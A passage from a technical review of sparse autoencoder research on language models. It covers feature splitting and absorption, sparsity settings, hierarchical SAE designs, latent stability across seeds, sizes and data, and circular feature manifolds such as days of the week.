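Dorrell tested the condition on an existing SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On a fresh sample of about 65,000 tokens, roughly 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of their 14 million pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again with no violations. The SAE also passed the test on English Wikipedia and two other broad collections of text.

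Violations appeared when the text was very different from the training data. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it was active almost everywhere, so a latent for "as" and "like" was never active without it. On OpenWebText, the two were not nested at all. On Python code, a latent for islands and beaches was active only alongside a latent for stray spaces.

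The SAE also failed when Dorrell applied it to activations from other layers. There were 146 violating pairs at layer 4 and 22 at layer 6, but none at layers 7 and 9, which are next to the layer it was trained on.

These failures show that passing the test is not automatic, but passing is still weak evidence that training removed hierarchies, because a single token on which the narrow latent is active without the broad one can be enough to pass. A dictionary that did contain the network's parents and children might also pass because its latents sometimes misfire. The condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, and Dorrell checked larger groups of latents only in samples.

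### Why splitting need not end

If two latents with different directions are active on the same input, a single latent pointing along their sum can replace them at a lower penalty:

$$\|z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2\| < z_1 + z_2$$

This saving favoured "blue square" in the coloured-shapes network, and an SAE with an unlimited dictionary can make it on every input. Dorrell, building on earlier mathematics, shows that the best possible solution then needs only one active latent per input, and that giving every data point its own latent is one such solution. A commenter on Till's post had described this degenerate dictionary.

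A dictionary can sometimes reach the optimum with far fewer latents, because data points on the same ray from the constant vector can share a latent. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm.

Adding another latent can also lower the loss as long as some input has a reconstruction error larger than λ/2. The penalty leaves an error of λ/2 along the direction of every active latent, so an input described by two perpendicular latents has an error of at least about 0.71λ. Adding a third latent for that input can therefore lower the loss.

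Variation in strength therefore both supports and weakens the case for realism. It helped to make the atomic dictionary unique in Peng and colleagues' theory. But if "blue" and "square" vary in strength independently, blue squares no longer lie on one ray, and the optimum with unlimited latents would have a separate latent for every degree of blueness in a square.

None of this depends on the data. Random points with no structure would also end up with a latent each, so continued splitting as a dictionary grows is little evidence about the network. The order in which latents split may be better evidence. A dictionary of a few thousand latents can represent only some distinctions, and which ones reduce the loss most depends on the activations. The early separation of digits from letters in Bricken and colleagues' SAE is therefore still informative, even if some split was bound to happen.

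Real SAEs may also stop well short of the limit, because a standard encoder may be too simple to pick out a single data point from billions of others.

### Absorption in the first-letter task

Absorption appeared in experiments before Dorrell's theory. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues first produced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features, all of strength 1. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When the second feature instead occurred only with the first, the SAE's first latent kept the right direction but did not activate if the second feature was present. The second latent's direction became the sum of both features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

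To find out whether this happens in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a property with a known right answer for every input, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts containing examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction separating words that start with that letter from the rest. They then looked for the matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

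One SAE on layer 3 had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But it did not activate on the word "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A latent for "short" activated instead.

This second latent's cosine similarity with the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually did on its own words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

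Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the information about the letter S that the SAE had stored in the "short" latent.

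This is the clearest evidence that an SAE can create a boundary that the network lacks. The probe and the intervention show that the network's category of words starting with S includes "short", though an analyst with only the dictionary might conclude that it doesn't. They don't show that "starts with S" is atomic, because a probe can find a useful direction even if it is made of simpler ones.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. It also cannot detect absorption after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a different token.

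They also found ordinary splits, such as one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They consider these less of a problem because an analyst can easily find both latents and combine them. The gaps left by absorption are much harder to spot because they look arbitrary. Someone using a latent to detect deceptive behaviour, for example, might not know which kinds of deception a narrower latent had taken over.

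### What the wrong sparsity level does

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but correlated features can mix even without a hierarchy. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular features, of which an average of two are active per input. The first feature tends to occur with each of the others. The SAE recovered all five features when it had an average of two active latents.

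The researchers then started an SAE at this correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, they picked up a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore include a negative amount of Harry Potter, only because the two rarely occur together.

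A larger toy model had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At a sparsity level of 5, the trained SAE learned an incorrect dictionary but had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing the true features had an error of 4.88. This undermines the common practice of preferring whichever SAE reconstructs best at a given sparsity level. When the level is too low, researchers following that practice would reject the correct dictionary.

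Allowing too many active latents did less harm, since many latents remained correct, whereas allowing too few damaged every latent.

The method for finding the right number of active latents assumes that a clean latent's direction should barely overlap with a typical input, while a mixed latent's will overlap with many inputs. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model, this overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100.

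The SAE that missed "short" had an average of 59 active latents. The first-letter results don't clearly support the explanation that this was too few. In that task, the cleanest latents appeared in SAEs with about 25 to 50 active latents in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. SAEs with more active latents missed fewer words but produced more false alarms.

There may be no single correct value of *k*, which would count against any theory that assumes one. In Gemma-2-2B, some directions appeared cleaner at 750 active latents than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The researchers suspect that the number was too low for some latents and too high for others.

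### Dorrell and the recovery theorems

Dorrell's condition and the recovery theorems seem to contradict each other, but both can be right because they use different criteria for judging dictionaries. Dorrell shows that a latent for dogs and one for labradors cannot stay strictly nested at an optimum. Peng and colleagues prove that a good enough dictionary will recover a parent and its children.

| | Penalty on total strength (Dorrell's setting) | Fixed limit on active latents (the recovery theorems) |
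|---|---|---|
| Cost of a second active latent | Its strength times λ | None, up to the limit |
| Nearly identical directions | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Dictionaries covered | Any size, at an exact optimum | Fewer latents than atoms, with close to the lowest possible error |
| Parent and child | Never strictly nested | Both recovered in common families, if strengths vary and the limit is right |
| More latents than atoms | Splitting continues | No useful work for the extra latents |

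The conflict arises because moving some of the dog direction into the labrador direction lowers a strength penalty but makes no difference under a fixed limit, provided both latents stay active. The reconstruction is unchanged as long as the strength of "dog" can fall to match. This is also why the hierarchical theorem of Peng and colleagues identifies the inputs on which a child latent is active but not its exact direction. Descriptions that are equally good under the fixed limit differ under the strength penalty, and the one with the lowest penalty leaves gaps in the parent latent's activity.

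A fixed limit on active latents can still reward combinations if it is too low, because merging two latents frees a place for another, which can reduce the error. This would explain why Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs, which have no strength penalty. It also fits a case in which Peng and colleagues made splitting disappear by allowing more active latents.

Both theories predict that latents in small or overly sparse dictionaries will mix a parent feature with its children. Under either theory, a parent feature's absence from the dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks it. The theories differ on what adding latents will do.

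The recovery theorems cover dictionaries with fewer latents than atoms, but part of the proof extends to larger dictionaries. Suppose *k* equals the true number *K* and the dictionary reproduces every activation exactly. If the atoms' strengths vary enough, the argument about intersecting planes still applies, so the larger dictionary must contain all the atoms. The remaining latents would never activate, because the activation determines which latents are active and how strongly.

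This relies on the ban on near-duplicates. With the constant γ from the theorems, two decoder directions must satisfy

$$\cos\theta \le 1-\gamma^2$$

A space of fixed dimension has room for only a limited number of directions this far apart. A dictionary with one latent per data point would soon break the rule, since many activations are almost identical. Standard training does not enforce the rule. Splitting would not benefit a TopK SAE with more latents than atoms and the right *k*, but it could still occur.

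A good test would therefore be to grow dictionaries past the number of atoms, training one set of SAEs with the penalty and another with a fixed limit. Synthetic data would allow this because the number of atoms is known. In a language model it isn't, so someone could always attribute continued splitting to a dictionary that was still too small.

Existing results from language models don't settle whether splitting comes from the network or from the training objective. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest TopK SAE, including chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Dorrell found no strictly nested pairs in a GPT-2 SAE trained with a penalty. Their theories predict this difference, but the SAEs came from different kinds of model. Peng and colleagues also looked for pairs with correlated activity, while Dorrell looked for pairs that were nested without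 exception.

### Objectives designed for hierarchies

If the objective causes splitting and absorption, changing it should change the latents. One simple change is to drop the rule that strengths cannot be negative. Dorrell describes a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that SAEs for Gemma 2 learned pairs of very active latents pointing in opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative strengths.

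Dorrell explains this with a network variable that takes values along a line. When the penalty is small, the best SAE uses one latent if the variable is at its lowest value more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise. The number of latents here comes from the SAE, but the variable they describe is in the data.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce absorption. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and training requires each dictionary to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. The smallest dictionary therefore has to cover as much as it can with a few broad latents.

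This changes the calculation for dogs. Suppose "dog" is in the small dictionary and "labrador" only in the large one, with perpendicular directions and strengths of 1. Silencing "dog" on a labrador would reduce the penalty by 0.59λ, as before. But the small dictionary would miss both the dog and labrador directions, and its squared error would rise from 1 to 2. Absorption would lower the total loss only if λ were above about 1.7, which is high enough to suppress most of the activity in the SAE. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption than in ordinary SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction.

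In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder instead. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, which finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on what is left. After it subtracts "dog", the remainder contains only what is particular to labradors, so the next latent doesn't have to repeat the dog direction. However, the encoder still favors latents that represent combinations of features. If the dictionary already has a "blue square" latent, that latent matches a blue square better than "blue" or "square" does, so the encoder will select it first.

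Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) similarly designed *Tree SAE* to learn hierarchies of features. Peng and colleagues think such designs may be less necessary than they seem, because a large standard SAE with a suitable sparsity level should recover broad and narrow features together.

A hierarchy found by one of these methods might belong to the network, or it might come from the method's design. In a Matryoshka SAE, the analyst decides how many latents go into each nested dictionary. In the coloured shapes example, a small dictionary that cannot hold every colour and shape would have to represent some as more basic than others, even though the network does not rank them. Training these SAEs on synthetic data with no hierarchy would test whether they produce one anyway.

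The first-letter task provides better evidence because the probe and the interventions show where "starts with S" should be active without relying on the new SAE. If a Matryoshka latent for "starts with S" is active on "short", a known mistake has been corrected. Most features have no independent test of where they should be active.

It is harder to argue that the method assumed a hierarchy when an ordinary SAE finds it, but the hierarchy can still come from the text. Everything written about hash browns is also about food, so two latents that track these topics will be nested even if the network handles them separately. The nesting shows that the SAE kept both levels of detail, which is interesting given Dorrell's result, but not that the network uses one to build the other.

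### Two networks with the same latents

One network might represent a labrador as the sum of a dog direction and a labrador direction, and a poodle as the sum of the same dog direction and a poodle direction. A second network might have no dog direction and instead represent each breed with a single direction equal to that breed's sum in the first network. If all strengths are fixed, the two networks have the same activations.

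Any SAE would treat the two networks alike. An ordinary SAE with enough latents would probably learn "labrador" and "poodle" but no general "dog" in either case. A realist could call the missing "dog" latent an artifact for the first network, which has a dog feature, but the same result would accurately describe the second. A Matryoshka SAE might recover "dog" from both networks, which would be correct only for the first.

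The two networks' activations can differ if strengths vary. When the dog and labrador strengths change independently, labradors in the first network spread out across a plane, while those in the second stay on a line. Finding such a spread would be a reason to prefer the two-part description. A broad latent's disappearance is not, because the objective can produce it in either network. Tracing splitting to the objective therefore removes an argument against atomic features but does not provide one for them.

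## Whether the same latents return across sizes, training runs and data

If a network builds its representations from atomic features, the common ones should turn up in any good dictionary, whatever its size, starting point or training text. If the analyst's choices determine the latents, as the pure artifact view holds, different choices should produce different latents. On the real-patterns view, almost any dictionary that compresses the activations should pick up a strong regularity, such as the one behind a latent for Arabic text, but there may be several equally good ways to divide up the weaker ones. Persistence is therefore strong evidence against the artifact view, but much weaker evidence for deciding between atomic features and real patterns.

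### Growing the dictionary

Peng and colleagues tested whether latents persist in larger dictionaries, using two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs on about 90 million texts, doubling the dictionary size from 512 latents up to 131,072. To compare two dictionaries, they linked every pair of decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, then found the largest set of links that used no latent twice. They counted a latent as persistent if this method paired it with a latent in every larger dictionary.

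In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions were persistent. The researchers also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new random seed, which changes the starting weights. This gives a baseline, since some latents change even when the size stays the same.

| Latents | Gemini, matched after retraining at the same size | Gemini, persistent | Nemotron, persistent |
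|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At 32,768 latents, the Gemini dictionary lost only slightly more latents when enlarged than when retrained, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that size determines what the latents are. Leask and colleagues had found that size mattered far more than retraining, but they counted in the other direction, looking in the smaller dictionary for matches to the larger one's latents. A latent for something that only the larger dictionary covers cannot have a match.

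A similarity of 0.7 is a lenient standard. In the coloured-shapes example, "blue square" barely matches "blue", so each of the six colour and shape latents could be matched to a different one of the nine compound latents. Persistence would then be 100% even though the larger dictionary had replaced every latent. Comparing activity avoids this mistake, because "blue" is active on a third of the inputs and "blue square" on a ninth, so their correlation is only 0.5. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by activity, again with a cutoff of 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096. These figures are still high, and they are better evidence than the ones based on directions.

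In the larger dictionaries, a latent's frequency predicted well whether it would persist, as the recovery principle implies. Scores were between 0.80 and 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Frequency predicted persistence less well in the smallest dictionaries.

Results from embedding models may not hold for text generators. Embedding models serve mainly to help a computer search for similar texts, while the internal layers of a text generator also have to track grammar, position and what to write next. Nobody has shown that latents in those layers persist to the same degree, and Peng and colleagues name this as a natural next test.

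The persistent latents are a small part of the largest dictionary, which has 131,072 latents. The 2,974 that persisted from the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 are 2.3% of that total, and the 15,881 that persisted from the dictionary of 32,768 are 12%. This does not contradict the recovery principle, which covers only the common atoms. But most of the latents in the largest dictionary have not been shown to persist, including many of the narrow ones that make splitting puzzling.

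### Changing the training text

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of text: the whole collection, the datasets based on Wikipedia, the datasets not based on Wikipedia, and two groups made by dividing the datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in a dictionary trained on a different selection.

For comparison, they ran principal component analysis on the same selections. This older method finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%. So the selections differed enough for a method to give different answers on them.

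However, principal components are easy to disturb. If the data vary about equally along two directions, a small change in the data can rotate the corresponding components. Beating this method therefore shows only that SAEs are more stable than a fragile alternative. The more impressive result is that two dictionaries trained on different datasets shared a quarter or more of their directions, because if the latents were artifacts, we would expect them to depend partly on the analyst's choice of text.

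### The latent for words in "a"

The third prediction was that broad latents lost to splitting would return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested this with categories whose members they knew in advance: the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent that best identified its members in one half of the data, then scored it on the other half. Average scores were highest in the two largest dictionaries for both broad and narrow categories.

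Words that start with "a" are the clearest case. In the Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent detected between 88% and 100% of the words in each of four groups: those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary of 2,048, the best latent for "a" still detected every "ah" word, but only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words, because those three groups now had their own latents. In the largest dictionary, one latent again detected at least 93% of each group, and the two-letter latents were still present. The molecular model predicts this pattern, in which the parent latent weakens and then returns.

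But the researchers had increased the number of active latents along with the dictionary size. They allowed 32 in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 in the next three sizes and 128 in the two largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the parent no longer faded. They did not test 32 active latents in dictionaries all the way up to 131,072, so the experiment doesn't show that size alone can bring back a lost parent.

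A realist can say that 32 active latents were too few, so the SAE merged the network's atom for "a" with its children instead of using them separately. On the artifact view, the analyst is deciding what the units are, because one setting produces a latent for "a" words, another removes it, and nobody knows which setting is right. The real-patterns view treats the number of active latents as a limit on the length of a description. A single latent for "ab" words works better when the limit is low, while separate latents for "a" and "ab" work better when it is higher. Both descriptions capture something about the same activations.

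The setting that preserved parents, 128 active latents, made dictionaries of size 4,096 less stable. Persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron, although the larger dictionaries in the comparison were the same as before. The realist reading would be more convincing if one setting both preserved parents and increased stability, but at this size two of its predictions favour different settings. This may be because a small dictionary has little use for 128 active latents. Still, the conflict means that researchers can't choose the right number of active latents by persistence alone.

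### Changing only the seed

The best-known evidence against persistence comes from SAEs that differ only in their random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% were.

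Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in no other. Some of these latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent matched to it in another SAE was almost unrelated. An analyst who trained only that second SAE might never have learned that the first latent was possible. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

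Their figures are closer to the Gemini results than they seem. At the same dictionary size, 54.5% of the Gemini latents matched after retraining, under a looser rule that compared only decoder directions. In both studies, a smaller share of latents matched in larger dictionaries. A realist can explain this by saying that every run finds the common atoms but a different subset of the many rare ones.

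Frequency does not always predict agreement so well. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents and three seeds on the even smaller Pythia-70M. With 64 active latents, 64% of latents had a match in both other runs. A latent's frequency predicted whether it had these matches with a score of only 0.61, not much better than guessing. They left out latents that were almost never active, which probably made prediction harder, but the result still suggests that frequency is only part of what makes a latent return.

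The share of stable latents also depended on how many were active, falling to 56% with 128 active latents and to 3% with 256. The second setting is extreme, because it uses 256 directions to describe a point in a space of only 512 dimensions, but Paulo and Belrose found the same tendency in Pythia-160M. Realists who blame strange latents on too few being active have to accept that allowing more usually makes separate runs agree less.

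### Whether disagreement means there is nothing to find

Two SAEs can disagree because the activations have no single best description, or because they have one that training did not find. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities with a theorem about SAEs trained on different amounts of data. The theorem guarantees that their latents will converge if the SAEs have the same objective, the smaller sample becomes representative as it grows, training approaches the best solution for its data, and all the best solutions contain the same latents. Only a failure of the last condition would count against a unique set of units.

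Their experiments suggest that training accounts for much of the disagreement. They compared SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million activations. By a strict standard, an SAE trained on 5 million activations shared 2% of its latents with that SAE, while one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Both reconstructed activations about as well as the SAE trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents would return.

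More training doesn't completely remove the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In a separate experiment that extended training to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%.

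Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often stood for phrases and broader topics.

Although the unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time, just as different pairs of axes can span the same plane. The unstable latents were therefore not just noise.

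To test whether latents can fail to reappear even when definite features exist, Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. They confined 20 of the features to a single plane and spread out the rest. SAEs recovered the 80 spread-out features almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

A network could have a feature that no SAE reliably finds, so instability doesn't prove that the feature is missing, though it isn't evidence that the feature exists either. Nobody stipulated which directions were correct in GPT-2, so the reproducible part of the space may be all there is to find. The real-patterns view can easily accept this, because that part of the space can be a real pattern without having privileged axes. A realist must also claim that it contains particular directions, which its stability doesn't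 show.

### Dictionaries designed to agree

Some researchers treat seed dependence as a defect to fix. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured the stability of SAEs trained on vision models as the average similarity between paired directions from different runs. A TopK SAE for DINOv2 scored 0.54, while their own version scored 0.93 with almost the same reconstruction accuracy.

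The researchers first summarize the training data with 32,000 typical points, each the centre of a cluster of similar activations. Every decoder direction in the new SAE must be a weighted average of these points, apart from a small correction. This keeps the dictionary close to real activations, but it also builds some of the agreement between runs into the method. In the published code outline, every latent starts at one of the typical points, so runs with the same list of points also start with the same dictionary.

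Agreement alone would therefore be weak evidence that the new latents are correct. Fel and colleagues provide better evidence. They assembled images from known objects, such as different gems, four to an image, and looked for a single latent for each object that was active exactly when the object was present. With DINOv2, their SAE's latents were right 94% of the time, compared with 81% for TopK. This tests the latents against what is in the images, though, and the network may have represented the objects in some other way.

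Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, take a more theoretical approach. They call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, would produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths. If one run has strengths *z*(*x*) and decoder directions *D*, and the other has *z*′(*x*) and *D*′, this means that

$$\|z(x)-\Pi z'(x)\|\le\varepsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \|D-D'\Pi^{\mathsf T}\|\le\varepsilon_D$$

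where Π reorders the latents and may flip their signs, and the two ε's are the permitted differences. Any two SAEs satisfy this if the permitted differences are large enough, so in practice identifiability is a matter of degree.

The definition includes the strengths because two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still use different latents for the same input. Suppose the dictionary has four directions that all lie in one plane. If strengths can be negative, any point in the plane is a combination of the first two directions and also of the last two. One SAE could use the first pair and the other SAE the last pair, and both could reconstruct every input equally well.

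Nelson and colleagues name three obstacles. Ordinary SAEs allow only positive strengths, so they often learn two opposite directions when one would be enough. Directions that are active together may be too similar for the activation to determine their strengths. The encoder may also be too simple to find the best strengths, even when the dictionary is right.

They make one change for each obstacle, allowing negative strengths, penalizing overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and replacing the encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They also prove that two SAEs will nearly agree if both reconstruct well, their directions are distinct enough, and the latents occur in varied combinations and strengths. A computer check in Lean showed that the original assumption about strengths was too weak, so they replaced it with one that requires the strengths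 to vary freely over some range. This excludes the coloured shapes, whose strengths are fixed, as does the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues.

On synthetic data with 4,096 known directions, the latents that two ordinary TopK SAEs used for the same input overlapped by only 11%. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to 49%, and all three changes together raised it to 99.7%.

On real networks, these changes did not consistently increase the overlap. For Pythia-160M, the overlap was 40% with TopK and 63% with negative strengths. Adding the penalty reduced it to 53%, and adding the new encoder reduced it to 38%, slightly below the TopK result. For DINOv2, the overlap was highest, at 59%, with negative strengths and the penalty, but it also fell with the new encoder. The new encoder gave the best reconstruction for both models, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets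 stuck in different solutions. The activations may also lack the structure that made the synthetic case easy, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Some researchers regard identifiability as a minimum requirement for finding a network's true mechanism, because two SAEs that find different mechanisms cannot both be right. On the real-patterns view, both can be right. Even if there is only one true mechanism, runs that agree could all be wrong about it.

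### A shared fact or a shared bias

In the coloured-shapes example, training runs can agree completely without finding any of the network's six features. With nine latents and one active at a time, every successful run would learn the same nine latents, each for a combination of colour and shape. The runs would agree because the method biases all of them towards combinations.

Something similar may explain why SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agree more across runs than TopK SAEs. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of latents were stable with the penalty and 52% with TopK at similar sparsity, although TopK reconstructed better. According to Dorrell's analysis, the penalty favours a description with gaps in its broad latents, so runs could agree because they share the same error.

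Lim and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a latent would return was having many similar directions around it, although they had expected isolated latents to be the most stable. Peng and colleagues treat clusters of similar directions as a sign of molecules, which should break up into atoms when the dictionary is large enough. If both are right, a realist should have the least trust in some of the most reproducible latents.

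There is also evidence that agreement depends on the network. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same method and settings to train SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the latents still scored well, so an analyst who relied on them might not have noticed the difference. The drop in stability rules out a shared bias that would make the method produce the same latents from any network, but not one that depends on structured activations, like the bias in the coloured shapes.

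The matches are also unlikely to be accidental. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its own directions but destroys any relation to the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair reached a similarity of 0.7. Matched latents in the original dictionaries also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

Finding the same latents in different networks would be a stronger argument for a shared fact. Peng and colleagues compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries. Because directions in two networks have no common coordinates, the researchers compared the latents' activity on 89 million texts. About 11,000 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had at least 0.5. The 11,000 pairs cover only 8% of each dictionary, but so many matches are very unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers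 suggest there may be "platonic atoms", features that any good model of human text would come to represent.

The two SAEs, however, used the same method and the same texts. One of the looser matches is a pair of latents for half-angle identities in trigonometry. Texts on that subject use distinctive words, so a program that only counted words could group them. The match might therefore reflect the texts and the SAEs' tendency to form compact groups, even if neither network has a special unit for these identities.

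One could check this by training the same kind of SAE on word counts from the same texts. If most of the 11,000 latents also appeared there, agreement between Gemini and Nemotron would be weak evidence about how either network works, because the word counts could explain it, though the networks might still represent those topics. Latents that appeared in both networks but not in the word counts would be much more interesting. Repeating the comparison with a method that has no preference for sparsity would show how many of them depend on the SAE.

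The decisive experiment needs networks whose features are known. Researchers could build one network that represents three colours and three shapes separately and another that has a single direction for each of the nine coloured shapes, then give both the same inputs. Feature strengths would have to vary, independently for colour and shape in the first network, so that the two networks' activations differ. The researchers would fix the SAE settings in advance and train many SAEs on each network. If the SAEs recovered six latents from the first network and nine from the second, their agreement would reflect how each network represents its inputs. If they produced the same nine compound latents for both, their agreement would reflect a bias of the method, however often those latents returned.

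## Whether activations are sums of separate features at all

The proposed experiment with two shape networks has a right answer because both networks were built to add up separate directions. Nobody built language models to do that, so their activations might have a definite structure that no list of directions describes well, such as a curve. People who argue from splitting tend to overlook this possibility. A method that uses only straight lines can approximate a curve with a few of them or with many, so the number of lines depends on the analyst even though the curve does not.

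### Days of the week in a circle

In the best-known example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Every day is equally close to the next, including Sunday to Monday, which would be impossible if the days lay in order along a straight line.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show the same circle in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model 420 prompts that each stated a time and a day, and recorded the activations at one layer. They also found that temperatures lay along a line, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Researchers call such shapes feature manifolds. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and each position on a feature manifold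 stands for a value of the concept.

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether these positions matter to the model by moving activations step by step along a manifold, for instance from the average activation for Wednesday to the average for Thursday. The model's predictions changed smoothly, which is good evidence that intermediate positions have effects. This doesn't show that the model treats the whole shape as one unit, because adjusting several separate features in proportion could also change the predictions smoothly.

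### How many latents a circle needs

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and an SAE covers it with *n* latents pointing in evenly spaced directions. Only one latent is active at a time, so each covers its own arc, or tile. For an activation at an angle φ from the nearest latent, the best strength is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. Since φ is never more than π/*n* in either direction, the average error is

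$$E(n)=\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

| Latents | Arc covered by each | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.4° | 0.064 |
| 14 | 25.7° | 0.017 |
| 28 | 12.9° | 0.004 |

Every activation has a squared length of 1, so seven latents capture about 94% of it. Adding latents always reduces the error. With *n* latents, the error is close to π²/(3*n*²) when *n* is large, so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter.

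When the activations fill in a circle, with Tuesday evening somewhere between Tuesday and Wednesday, seven is no more natural a number of latents than any other. It would be a natural place to stop if the activations fell on exactly seven points, because seven latents would then reproduce them perfectly. The positions of the latents around the circle are arbitrary too, since rotating all of them by the same angle leaves the error unchanged.

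An analyst who compared the dictionaries with seven and 14 latents might report that "Tuesday" had split into "Tuesday morning" and "Tuesday evening". This split is more like adding a digit to a measurement than discovering two atoms or dividing "Tuesday" into random halves. Naming one latent out of 14 takes one more bit than naming one out of seven, and the error falls by about as much as if the sender had written the angle itself with one more binary digit. The analyst chooses how finely to round the activation's position on the circle, but the position itself doesn't depend on that choice.

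Latents spaced around a circle can also pass tests of persistence, even though the circle has no preferred directions. Any direction on the circle is within 25.7 degrees of one of the seven latents, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.90. With the usual cutoff of 0.7, all seven would therefore have matches in every evenly spaced dictionary of the same size or larger. Comparing activity is again stricter, since a latent from the dictionary of seven has a correlation of only about 0.5 with its best match in the dictionary of 28.

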